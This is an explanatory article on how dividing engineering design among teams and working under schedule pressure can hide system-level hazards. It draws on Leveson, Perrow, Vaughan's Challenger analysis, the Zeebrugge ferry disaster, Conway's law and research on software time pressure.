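# How divided and rushed engineering design loses sight of system-level safety

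## What is system-level safety, and why can no single team see it?

System-level safety means that a whole engineered system, such as an airliner, a chemical plant or a spacecraft, is free from accidents, including those caused by how its parts work together. Many teams, often in several companies, design such a system, and each knows its own part far better than the rest. Organisational fragmentation is the division of one design among teams, firms or documents so that nobody sees or checks the whole. Together with pressure to finish on time, it is one explanation for disasters in which many capable people missed a danger, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

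### Why companies divide large designs

No one person can understand all of a modern aircraft. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) observes that only a few experts understand how some systems operate, and that even those experts sometimes have incomplete information about what the systems might do. Companies therefore split a design into workstreams, which are separate parts of the project, each with its own team, goals and deadlines. Each team works to a specification, a written statement of what its part must do and under what conditions.

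An interface is any point where one part or team depends on another, such as the connection between a plug and its socket or between a sensor and the software that reads it. An interface can also be an assumption, as when one team counts on another team's equipment staying below a certain temperature. Dividing the work this way saves effort because a team can ignore almost everything beyond its own specification and interfaces, but it also means the team can test its part only against the requirements it has.

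### How two sound parts make a dangerous pair

For a hypothetical electric bus, one team builds the battery pack, which must report its temperature every 10 seconds. Another builds the charger, which must cut the current within 5 seconds of any report above 60°C. During a fast charge on a hot day, the pack can warm by 1°C per second, and its cells catch fire at 72°C.

Suppose the pack reports exactly 60°C, which the charger correctly accepts. Ten seconds later the pack has reached 70°C and reports again. The charger takes the 5 seconds its specification permits to respond, and the cells ignite as the pack heats from 70°C to 75°C during that time.

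Both parts pass every test in their specifications. The battery team knows the heating rate and the charger team knows the reaction time, but only someone who adds the two delays can see the danger. A report every 2 seconds would remove the danger by keeping the pack's peak to 67°C, and a limit of 50°C would do the same with a peak of 65°C. But neither team has a fault to correct, so neither has a reason to ask for either change. Engineers can call this an interaction hazard, a danger that comes from how parts work together even when each meets its specification.

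In Leveson's account, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its landing legs and software both did what their requirements called for. The legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software engineers were working from information that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the descent engines.

### Reliability and safety

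Leveson uses the lander to distinguish reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause unplanned and unacceptable loss. If a specification requires the wrong behaviour, a perfectly reliable part will behave wrongly every time.

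A system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. A chemical plant may run without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Operators who depart from the written procedure are, strictly speaking, unreliable, but some have prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure did not fit the circumstances. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it does so at a higher pressure, and the damage may be worse.

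Leveson calls the lander's loss a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which a part breaks or stops working. She says interaction accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex. One spacecraft cannot establish that trend, but its loss does show that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system.

A team cannot determine whether the whole system is safe by examining its own part more carefully. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give the example of a valve in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. An inspector can judge the valve's reliability by examining the valve, but the plant's safety depends on how the valve interacts with the other equipment and often with the plant's surroundings.

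### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling together expose a system to accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called system accidents. Interactive complexity means that components can interact in unplanned and unexpected ways, in sequences that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that each part is closely linked to many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest. In the invented bus example, the two delays combine in a way neither team planned, and a driver has only seconds to step in.

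Perrow concluded that societies should not build such systems where an accident would have extremely serious consequences. Dulac and colleagues accept his two conditions but find the conclusion too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (backup parts). They argue that designers can also, for example, remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its couplings. They agree with him that backups add complexity and can themselves cause harm. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

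For divided design work, the main point of disagreement is whether dangerous connections are a fixed property of an advanced technology or partly a matter of choice. If Perrow is right that they are fixed, better organisation can help only to a limited extent. His critics' view implies that designers can reduce the number of connections that anyone has to watch. Doing so often means some loss of performance, because engineers use tight coupling to make systems do more or work more efficiently.

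### Counting the interfaces

Each of *n* teams can pair with *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs when each pair is counted once. Ten teams have 45 possible interfaces between pairs and 30 teams have 435, so tripling the number of teams multiplies the possible interfaces by nearly ten. Some hazards arise only when three parts combine, and the number of possible trios grows even faster, from 120 among ten teams to 4,060 among 30.

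These figures are upper limits. In a good modular design, engineers put the parts that depend heavily on one another into the same module and connect the modules at a few well-defined points. If each of 30 teams in a row depended only on its immediate neighbours, the design would have 29 interfaces out of a possible 435, or one in fifteen.

Dulac and colleagues attribute much of the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, with limited and controlled handovers between them. Ample distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

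The saving is real only if the pairs assumed not to interact really don't. Two pieces of equipment that exchange no signals may still affect each other because they sit in the same bay. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, lists vibration, leaking fluid, heat from nearby equipment and electromagnetic emission among the internal conditions to consider. Whoever decides which pairs the designers can safely leave alone has to understand both pieces of equipment in each pair.

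### Hazard analysis and the severity scale

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a severity rating for each. According to the *STPA Primer*, a guide to one method, different methods share the goal of identifying the scenarios that lead to hazards and losses so that engineers can eliminate or control them.

In civil aviation, the search for hazards starts early, with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts take a function the aircraft must perform, such as slowing down on the runway, ask what would happen if it failed or occurred at the wrong moment, and rate the severity of the result. The rating determines how rare the event must be. Under the FAA's guidance, the three most severe ratings are as follows.

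| Severity | What the event would do | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins or significantly increase the crew's workload; possibly injure people | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduce safety margins, overload the crew so far that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely, or seriously injure or kill a small number of other people | About 1 in 10 million |
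| Catastrophic | Kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

The two milder grades are "minor" and "no safety effect". The rating also determines how thorough the analysis must be. For a major condition, experienced judgement and comparison with similar systems may be enough, but the FAA expects a very thorough assessment of any hazardous or catastrophic condition. A rating that is too low therefore weakens both the requirement and the scrutiny.

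Once the detailed design exists, the manufacturer prepares system safety assessments, typically one for each system on the aircraft. Each documents the argument that the system's failures are rare enough for the harm they could do. These assessments follow the division of the engineering work, and a further one then considers all the systems together. The combined assessment is important because, the FAA warns, conditions that are minor or major individually may have hazardous or catastrophic effects in combination. Two teams could each correctly rate a failure of their own system as "major" even though the two failures together could destroy the aircraft. The acceptable probability of that outcome is 10,000 times lower than that of a major failure.

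For this reason, the FAA accepts separate functional hazard assessments for each system only where the interactions are relatively simple and the analysts have properly considered the interfaces. For complex or integrated systems, it advises starting with the whole aircraft. This guidance replaced a 1988 version, so aircraft that the FAA approved before August 2024 did not benefit from it.

Pilots are part of the system too, and there is an interface between them and the designers, who may never meet them. If a failure produces a recognisable warning and the necessary response does not overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew will respond successfully. The FAA asks manufacturers to check that assumption with pilots and human-factors specialists, among others.

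### Telling fragmentation from other causes

In a pure case of fragmentation, everyone is honest, skilled and adequately staffed, but a hazard survives because nobody's job includes putting the pieces together. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for a related effect, in which an organisation's structure keeps information from people without anyone intending to hide it. Hazards can also go unaddressed because of concealment, incompetence or understaffing, which have little to do with how a company divides its work. In concealment, somebody knows of the hazard and keeps it from people who need to know. Incompetence is a mistake within a team's own part that ordinary professional skill would have caught. Understaffing means that the people responsible for a check lack the time or the colleagues to carry it out.

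Real accidents seldom result from fragmentation or time pressure alone. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, timetables and operation did not know how their decisions affected one another, according to an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen that Dulac and colleagues reproduce. Leveson also describes how the first officer, to keep to the schedule, returned to the wheelhouse before the ship dropped its moorings instead of staying to see the doors closed.

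*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) traces the discipline of system safety to the American Atlas and Titan missile programmes of the 1950s. Every designer, manager and engineer on those projects was responsible for safety, but nobody was specifically assigned to the safety of the whole system, and many interface problems went unnoticed until it was too late. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos during testing.

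The accidents Leveson quotes from an Air Force handbook have quite different causes. In one silo, managers continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, and a fire destroyed the missile. In another, a weakness in the design allowed a single hydraulic failure to drop a 120-ton door, killing five people. Some launches failed because gyroscopes and electrical plugs were reversed, others because managers under schedule pressure went ahead despite contrary indications.

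The closest example to an interaction hazard is the loss of a silo whose lift had counterweights suited only to raising a fuelled missile for firing. Nobody had considered that, after an exercise, the crew would have to lower the missile with its fuel still aboard. The drive mechanism failed in the last five feet. Even here, the handbook's account leaves open whether two teams each failed to take on the requirement or one designer forgot it.

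## How does dividing the work hide a hazard?

Several people can each have part of the evidence for a hazard without any of them seeing the hazard. Researchers in sociology, engineering and computing have described different ways this happens, and a single accident may involve more than one.

### Facts that nobody puts together

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) studied the public inquiries into three major disasters to learn how organisations miss large dangers. He found that in each case institutions held rigid beliefs, officials neglected complaints from outsiders, and another problem, which he called a decoy, drew attention away from the real one.

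His later book, *Man-Made Disasters*, drew on British inquiries from an 11-year period. Its central idea is that disasters incubate, developing over a long time while people ignore or misunderstand the warning signs or come to see them as normal. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) reviewed later research and also put much of the blame on difficulties with information, which filter out warnings during incubation.

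Suppose a chemical plant's purchasing department switches to a cheaper pump seal. It files the supplier's data sheet, which warns that strong alkalis soften the seal. A year later, the cleaning department adopts an alkaline fluid. The maintenance crew starts replacing more seals than usual but spends most of its time on an unrelated problem, a noisy motor. Neighbours complain of a smell, and the press office tells them the plant is within its legal limits. Anyone who read all four sets of records would expect a serious leak, but no one has a reason to read them all.

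The pattern is much easier to see afterwards. A large plant keeps thousands of records, nearly all of which combine harmlessly. An investigator who knows about the leak knows which four to pull out. Turner's inquiries all followed disasters, so we can't tell from them how often scattered information does no harm.

### Reports that shrink on the way up

*Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) counts the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the accidents that incubate in this way. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters, had failed and let hot gas escape. For years, NASA had been finding O-ring damage after flights.

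In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she expected to find misconduct but concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. Part of her explanation is structural secrecy, her term for the way an organisation's structure can keep information from reaching people and also affect how they interpret the information they do receive.

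Engineers knew the most about the O-rings. As early as 1977, Leon Ray of NASA wrote that leaving the joint's design unchanged would be unacceptable. He listed alternatives and later joined the team that implemented them. After flights with O-ring damage, engineers analysed the damage and wrote the risk assessments. Some of the engineers who wrote them later opposed the Challenger launch, including Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol, the booster contractor. Both Ray and Boisjoly accepted the risk until the night before the launch.

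The managers of the booster project also knew about the damage, but it was one problem among many. After a flight in 1985 with extensive damage, NASA managers imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for serious safety issues. The project manager then waived it before each remaining flight. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

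Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo. Vaughan argues that readers at NASA did not take the word as a sign of alarm, because it was an official category in a system that ranked the possible failures of the shuttle's 60,000 parts. More than 700 parts had the same rating as the boosters, so the label gave managers little help in deciding which parts to worry about.

Senior officials depended on the Flight Readiness Review, four meetings held at successively higher levels before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and might argue for a whole day. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data or the ambiguity. According to Vaughan, everyone knew that O-ring damage kept recurring, but senior officials lacked the detail that might have led them to question whether it was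 acceptable. Outside safety inspectors were no better informed, because they visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had defined it as serious.

The shortened reports correctly stated the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle could fly. A fuller report would have had the same conclusion, though it would have given senior officials more reason to ask questions. The filtering therefore helps explain why nobody higher up stepped in, but not why the people with all the data judged the risk acceptable.

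### Structural secrecy and the normalisation of deviance

Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, summarises the normalisation of deviance as a process in which NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly and then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine. When engineers found damage, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight then made that decision a precedent for the next one. The signals were also confusing, because several flights without damage might follow a repair, or the damage might seem to have a cause that was unlikely to recur.

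Vaughan gives three causes for the normalisation of deviance, which work together. The first is the sequence of precedents. The second is what she calls the culture of production, in which both engineers and managers regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of their profession. The third is structural secrecy, which kept others from interrupting the process.

Normalisation and structural secrecy call for different remedies. Normalisation can happen within a single team that sees all the evidence every day, so merging departments would not stop it. Structural secrecy requires at least two groups, one of which depends on the other for information about the risk. An accident report that shows only a gradual acceptance of damage is therefore not evidence that dividing the work hid anything.

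### The Rogers Commission's account

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former attorney general, to investigate the accident. It learned that Thiokol engineers had objected to the launch in a teleconference the night before because they feared how the forecast cold would affect the O-rings. NASA managers decided to launch anyway and did not tell their superiors about the dispute.

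The commission's report called flawed decision-making a contributing cause. It described managers who broke rules and overrode their engineers under pressure from budgets and the launch schedule. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each flight that survived O-ring erosion as a reason to risk another. On this account, the main problem was that people in authority heard a warning, rejected it and kept quiet about it.

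Vaughan replies that the commission mistook NASA's normal procedures for violations. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, came from a written process that predated the first shuttle flight. It also appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts. A waiver was a signed exception that NASA granted after an extra review, but the commissioners thought it meant that managers had ignored a rule. She also objects that, of the fifteen working engineers on the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

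In her view, the commission itself suffered from structural secrecy. It had three months for the whole inquiry, so it recruited government investigators, who conducted 160 interviews averaging 40 to 60 pages. The investigators then briefed the commissioners on which topics and witnesses were important, and information lost detail and context along the way.

Vaughan's case is strongest for the years before 1986, when documents from the time show that NASA followed its own rules. But NASA could follow its procedure for accepting risk and still accept a risk it shouldn't have. Her history confirms part of Feynman's complaint, because NASA did treat successful flights as precedents, although she stresses that it also relied on engineering analysis.

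Vaughan's explanation is less convincing for the final night. The engineers' objection reached the booster managers, so the division of work did not hide it from them. It did not reach the managers' superiors, who relied on those managers to report it. The commission called this suppression, while Vaughan sees people conforming to the established way of making decisions. She interviewed the five key NASA managers in 1992, six years after the accident, and they had an obvious interest in an account that blamed no one. When she sent her draft to the participants she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

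The teleconference also left each participant knowing only what happened in their own room and what came over the line from the other two locations. Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought them all together afterwards to compare accounts. Many details of the evening were new to them when they read Vaughan's reconstruction.

### Savings that use up a shared margin

People had identified the danger to Challenger and written about it. Jens Rasmussen was more concerned with dangers that accumulate from many sensible decisions, none of which looks like a warning. His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose separate decision-makers did not know how their choices affected one another.

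Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, mapped the decisions that led to the ferry's capsizing. Some made the ship less stable. The shipyard added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely exceeded their stated loads, and passenger managers allowed too many people aboard. Others changed how the crew docked the ship. The company moved the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and its operations managers put the crew under time pressure. Decision-makers in different parts of the company were each trying to be cost-effective.

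Rasmussen explains the drift with three limits on any kind of work. Beyond one limit the company fails financially, beyond another the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the last the operation is unsafe. Managers try to avoid financial failure and staff try to avoid overwork, and both efforts tend to move everyday practice towards the safety limit.

Designers of hazardous systems usually provide several layers of protection, so people may not notice how close they are to an accident. When someone weakens one layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How much one person can safely change therefore depends on which layers other people have already weakened.

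Suppose a ferry can safely carry 100 tonnes more than its normal load. Four departments know this figure, and each decides on its own to add 30 tonnes. After three decisions, the ship is carrying 90 extra tonnes and is still safe. The fourth brings the total to 120 tonnes, which is over the safe limit. That decision is no worse than the other three, but an investigator who looks only for the last error before an accident will blame the department that made it.

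Rasmussen therefore argues that if an extra safety measure had prevented the final error, another error would very likely have caused an accident later. He bases this on court reports from Zeebrugge and from the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. The claim is hard to test, since nobody can rerun a company's history without the error. He also puts much of the blame on cost pressure, which might have led a single manager in charge of the whole ferry to overload it too. But that manager could at least have added up the loads.

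### Dividing the task and neglecting to reassemble it

Divided work may hide a hazard even without cost pressure. In *Coordination neglect*, Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer (2000), who study behaviour in organisations, trace the problem to people's everyday ideas about how to organise work. An organisation has to divide a task and then integrate the results, but Heath and Staudenmayer argue that people concentrate on the dividing, a habit they call partition focus. A related habit, component focus, leads people to work on one part without paying enough attention to the parts it depends on.

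Poor communication makes both habits more harmful. One cause is the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know well. In the earlier electric bus example, the battery engineers might never mention that their pack can warm by 1°C per second because this seems too basic to them, and the charger engineers would not know to ask.

Croshere (2022), in a company blog post that draws on military historians, uses the US Navy in the Battle of the Atlantic as an illustration. Scout planes can find threats, but this doesn't help a merchant ship unless someone reroutes the ship. On his account, the Navy neglected this kind of coordination in 1942 and made it a priority in May 1943. The example is clear, but it is weak evidence because much else about the war changed in those months.

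Investigators can look for coordination neglect in a project's own plans. A plan might assign every component an owner, a budget and a deadline but give nobody the time or authority to examine how the components interact. If so, the gap existed before anyone withheld a report or cut costs. The next section explains how schedule pressure can make such a gap worse.

### Conversations that never took place

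Heath and Staudenmayer's argument concerns how people think about a task, but dividing the work also affects the design itself. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, the programmer Melvin Conway (1968) argued that organisations are bound to produce designs whose structure copies their own lines of communication. Programmers call this Conway's law.

He asks the reader to draw a system as circles joined by lines, where each circle is a subsystem and each line is an interface. If two subsystems communicate in a way that matters to the system's operation, the groups that designed them must have negotiated and agreed on how. If the subsystems don't communicate, their designers had nothing to negotiate. A drawing of the design groups and the communication between them would therefore have the same shape as the drawing of the system, except that one group may have designed several subsystems.

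Conway gives the example of a research organisation that had eight people to write two compilers. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can carry out. Managers assigned five people to one compiler and three to the other. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Conway's few examples and informal argument don't establish a law. He later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. Researchers have since tested the idea statistically, and a later section covers their results. The system's structure can also influence how the work is divided, because a sensible manager gives closely related parts to people who already talk to each other. Conway allows for this, since in his account designers choose a preliminary concept of the system before they divide the work.

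His argument covers only the interactions that somebody intended. Neighbouring parts can also affect each other through heat or vibration, and if their designers have never spoken, nobody has specified that interaction or planned a test for it. The most serious safety hazards therefore lie between parts that interact physically but whose designers are not in contact.

Large organisations have many pairs of people with no direct official line of communication. Conway notes that managers usually give each person one superior and at most about seven subordinates, and that official communication often follows the chain of command. A group of 50 people contains 1,225 possible pairs, but a strict chain of command connects only 49 of them, or 4 per cent, because everyone except the head has a single line upwards. An engineer with a question for someone in another department would have to send it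 up to a manager they share and back down the other side, and somebody could shorten it at each step.

When teams don't talk to each other, they also have fewer remedies. Conway argues that any way of organising a design team rules out some designs, because the communication paths those designs need don't exist. He adds that one group will almost never compromise its own design for another group's benefit unless it absolutely has to. On the bus, the battery could report its temperature more often, but the battery team would have to do that work to solve a problem that appears only when its pack is connected to another team's charger.

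### A test for later cases

The mechanisms suggest three questions about any accident: who knew what, who needed to know it, and which boundary lay between them. Here are the answers for the two main cases so far, with Challenger's final night listed separately from the years before it.

| Case | Who knew what | Who needed it | The boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, before 1986 | Engineers knew the full data on O-ring damage, including the contradictions | Officials at the top launch review and outside safety inspectors | Levels of review that shortened the evidence, and inspectors' reliance on NASA's own engineers |
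| Challenger, the night before launch | Booster managers knew that Thiokol engineers had objected to launching in the cold | The managers' superiors | The managers themselves, who did not report the dispute |
| *Herald of Free Enterprise* | Each department or company knew about its own change to the ship, its load or its timetable | Anyone able to add the changes together and stop the ship from sailing | The borders between departments and between companies |

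Fragmentation is a good explanation only if one person knew about the hazard, a different person needed to know, and the ordinary arrangement of the work kept the information from passing between them. Concealment is a different explanation, and it is how the Rogers Commission saw the night before Challenger's last launch. If nobody knew the crucial fact, the cause may be a technical error or a gap in scientific knowledge. If the person with the power to act knew and went ahead, the explanation has to be judgement or pressure.

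## What does schedule pressure add?

Divided work can hide a hazard even when nobody is in a hurry, but a tight deadline makes this more likely. Teams commonly shorten a project through concurrent development, which means starting a task before other people have finished the tasks it depends on. They therefore begin without all the information they need, and the deadline leaves them less time to notice when that information changes.

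### A correct analysis that goes out of date

In the earlier electric bus example, the battery pack reported its temperature every 10 seconds and the charger took up to 5 seconds to respond. Suppose the charger team has to start before the battery team has chosen its cells. The battery team expects the pack to warm by 0.5°C per second, so an analyst calculates that, in the worst case, a pack that reports exactly 60°C will reach 67.5°C before the charger cuts the current. The cells catch fire at 72°C, so the pack stays below that temperature. The analysis is correct for the expected warming rate, and the analyst files it.

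Three months later, the battery team switches to cells that store more energy but heat up by 1°C per second. It tells the cooling team, which obviously needs to know. It doesn't think to tell the charger team, because the new pack has the same plug and sends the same signals. The worst case is now 75°C, but the figure on file is still 67.5°C. With the launch close, a manager who sees a completed analysis has little reason to order another. The next section describes how Boeing also made a late change to MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes.

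Testing the real pack with the real charger could still catch the mistake. But integration testing, in which engineers check the parts together, needs finished parts, so it comes last and earlier delays cut into its time. If four earlier stages each overrun by two weeks and the launch date stays the same, a ten-week test period shrinks to two weeks. The testers will probably still test an ordinary charge but skip the test of a fast charge on a hot day. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, gives these accumulated delays as one reason why time pressure appears most often in testing.

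Hurried teams also write less down. In one survey in the review, designers named lack of time or budget as the most common reason for not recording why they had made a choice. Without that record, an engineer can't easily tell which conclusions a later change has undermined.

### How often a team is working from old information

*Scheduling Software Development*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, describes managing design assumptions as a typical difficulty on large software projects. A calculation with invented numbers helps show why.

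Suppose a team's work depends on ten facts about other teams' parts. Each fact changes at random, on average once every 20 weeks. News of a change takes 4 weeks to reach the team, so the team is wrong about any fact that has changed in the past 4 weeks.

The expected number of changes to one fact in that time is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. If changes occur at random, the probability of no change is exp(−0.2), or about 82 per cent, so the team's version of that fact has about an 18 per cent chance of being out of date. The probability that none of the ten facts has changed is exp(−2), or about 14 per cent. At any given moment, the team therefore has about an 86 per cent chance of being wrong about at least one of them.

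If news arrived in 2 weeks instead of 4, the chance would fall only to about 63 per cent. For it to fall to 10 per cent, news would have to arrive within about a day and a half.

A deadline can affect both numbers in the formula, the rate of change and the delay. When tasks overlap, more changes affect things that other teams already rely on, and busy people may take longer to tell those teams. If the rate and the delay both doubled, the 86 per cent would rise to more than 99.9 per cent.

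The model treats the ten facts as independent, but a single decision, such as the choice of a new cell, can change several at once. If all ten always changed together, the team would be out of date only 18 per cent of the time, though it would then be wrong about all ten. The model also does not account for changes that come in bursts, news that never arrives (as with the charger team), or teams that protect themselves by freezing the design and checking every assumption before they approve it. Most importantly, many outdated assumptions do no harm, so 86 per cent is not the probability of a hazard, let alone an accident.

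### Work that only looks finished

A manager who counts completed tasks would include the old bus analysis. In *The Rework Cycle*, Cooper argued that managers need to know the quality of completed work as well as the amount, because some of it is "undiscovered rework", meaning work that has to be redone but that nobody has noticed yet.

In *The Liar's Club*, Ford and Sterman (2003) studied projects that reach about 90 per cent completion on schedule, then stall and take about twice as long as planned. One chip project, which they call Python, was scheduled for 39 weeks and stayed close to schedule for 20, but it was 73 per cent complete at the deadline and finished in week 69. They partly attribute such delays to overlapping teams, which work without final information and so release more work that will need changes. In a companion paper, Ford and Sterman (2003) explain that a team that finds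 a fault in work it has received also has to confer with the team that did the work before anyone revises it.

They also found people hiding faults they knew about. At one defence contractor, the weekly meeting of team leaders was called "the liars' club" because everyone concealed that their own subsystem was late. Each leader hoped somebody else would have to admit to a problem first, so that the schedule would slip for everyone and the others could catch up without taking the blame. At an electronics company, engineers delayed reporting problems to avoid the paperwork that a design change required.

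Ford and Sterman built a computer simulation of the Python project to estimate the effect. They compared a version in which nobody hid known faults with one in which every team before the testing stage hid all of them.

| Result of the simulation | No concealment | Full concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 62 weeks | 77 weeks |
| Total work, including work done again | 134% of the project's scope | 200% |
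| Errors left in the finished product | Less than 1% of scope | 6.8% |
| Time saved by overlapping the stages 50% more | Almost 30 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Errors left with that extra overlap | 1.4% of scope | 9.8% |

Concealment and overlap make each other worse because, by the time a hidden fault comes to light, other teams have built more work on top of it. But these results come from a model that Ford and Sterman fitted to one project, not from measurements. To make it fit, they estimated that the real teams had concealed half of the rework they discovered. The simulation covers errors of every kind and doesn't measure how many were dangerous.

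In the liars' club, dividing the work encourages concealment, even though concealment and fragmentation are rival explanations of an accident. Managers judge each team on its own part, and another team might always cause the delay first. A single team responsible for everything could still mislead its managers, but it would have no other team's delay to hide its own.

Other evidence on whether pressure keeps people quiet is mixed. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) maps 112 studies of whether team members feel able to admit mistakes and raise concerns. Workload and resource pressures were among the recurring barriers. Kuutila and colleagues report an experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to pass on bad news, though participants in an experiment don't risk their careers by doing so.

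Problems found late in one project can harm other projects too. *Past the Tipping Point*, which the MIT management researcher Nelson Repenning wrote with two colleagues, defines firefighting as the unplanned use of resources to fix problems found late in a product's development. An engineer who joins the firefighting on one product stops doing early design work on the next, which makes late problems more likely there too. In *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (2001), Repenning concluded that many of the methods then in use for planning staff and projects were necessary but not sufficient to prevent firefighting. He was trying to explain why product development performs poorly, not why accidents happen.

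### What researchers found in software projects

Most of the statistical research on time pressure in design concerns software. Kuutila and colleagues compared results from company records and experiments. Seven papers found that time pressure made work faster or reduced the effort it took, two found that it did so up to a point, and two found the opposite. Nine papers found that it reduced quality. Three found that it improved quality, but two of those results were far from statistically significant.

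Two studies in their review cover topics close to concurrent development. Cataldo measured time pressure in multi-site software projects by the number of tasks that ran at the same time. The expected number of defects was 47.1 per cent higher at the greatest overlap than at the least. Cataldo and Herbsleb later examined 1,195 features in one large project and found that each extra week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8 per cent lower likelihood of failure when developers integrated it. Both findings are associations, and the features that got more time may have differed in other ways.

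In a case study at a telecom company, a technical problem needed one solution for all teams. The teams were under pressure and each had its own budget, so none wanted to pay for that solution. At least 12 teams used the same cheap patch instead.

Researchers have also looked for a U-shaped curve, in which projects take longest when pressure is either very low or very high. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, found one in records from an IT company. They defined pressure as the share of a team's own time estimate that managers cut, and projects finished soonest when the cut was 55 per cent. By that measure, a team that asked for 20 weeks would finish soonest if given 9. The figure is hard to take literally because the sample was small and teams that expect a cut may ask for more time than they need.

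Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, expected to see the same U-shaped curve in 66 projects at a technology company with annual revenue of $25 billion. They found it for budget pressure but not for schedule pressure, where tighter schedules went with shorter projects. Their study is therefore not evidence that a moderate deadline works best. They suggest that clients' involvement may have reduced the benefits of schedule pressure.

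More recently, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia examined 371 releases of eight open-source programs in *Racing Against the Clock* (2025). They used a tool that estimates how long poorly written code would take to fix. This estimate clearly increased as release dates approached in four of the programs and did not change significantly in the other four. They found no evidence that the deadlines caused the increases.

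### When a deadline helps, and when extra time does not

A deadline can make people concentrate on what the product needs. In one experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, testers who were short of time each found fewer defects, but found more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers could together find 71 per cent more defects for the same total effort.

How managers divide up the time also matters. A survey of software teams found that performance improved with pressure up to a point and then declined. Where managers were good at setting interim milestones, synchronising tasks and changing priorities, pressure brought only the benefits. If every team also published its latest changes at milestones two weeks apart, nobody who read the updates would be working from information more than two weeks old.

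In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, Austin (2001) used a mathematical model of developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. He found that adding slack to deadlines does not always preserve quality. As Nan and colleagues explain it, if hardly anyone can meet the deadlines, missing one carries less shame and developers take the time to do the work properly. Edbert and colleagues cite two later experiments that support the model. Setting deadlines that hardly anyone can meet would be risky at the carmaker where a manager told researchers that missing a product launch was the one thing "they shoot you for".

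A slow project can also lose sight of the whole system. In the invented example, the ten facts change a total of 26 times a year. If one notice in 20 fails to arrive, a one-year project misses an average of 1.3 changes and a two-year project misses 2.6, unless later notices correct them. People also leave over time and take their knowledge with them.

*Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (Sadik, Joublin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 104 members of 14 student teams that build rovers for an annual competition, and found both problems. Most of the teams divided their work by subsystem. Just over half of the respondents complained of late or missing updates, and 65 per cent named too little early testing as a cause of delay. Two of the teams had kept fewer than a tenth of the previous year's members. Newcomers often had to work out for themselves why their predecessors had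 designed a part the way they did. Respondents said they had to rush the documentation. More time would have helped with that, but a longer project also gives more people time to leave. Since every team faced the same competition, the survey can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of turnover.

### Defects are not the same as hazards

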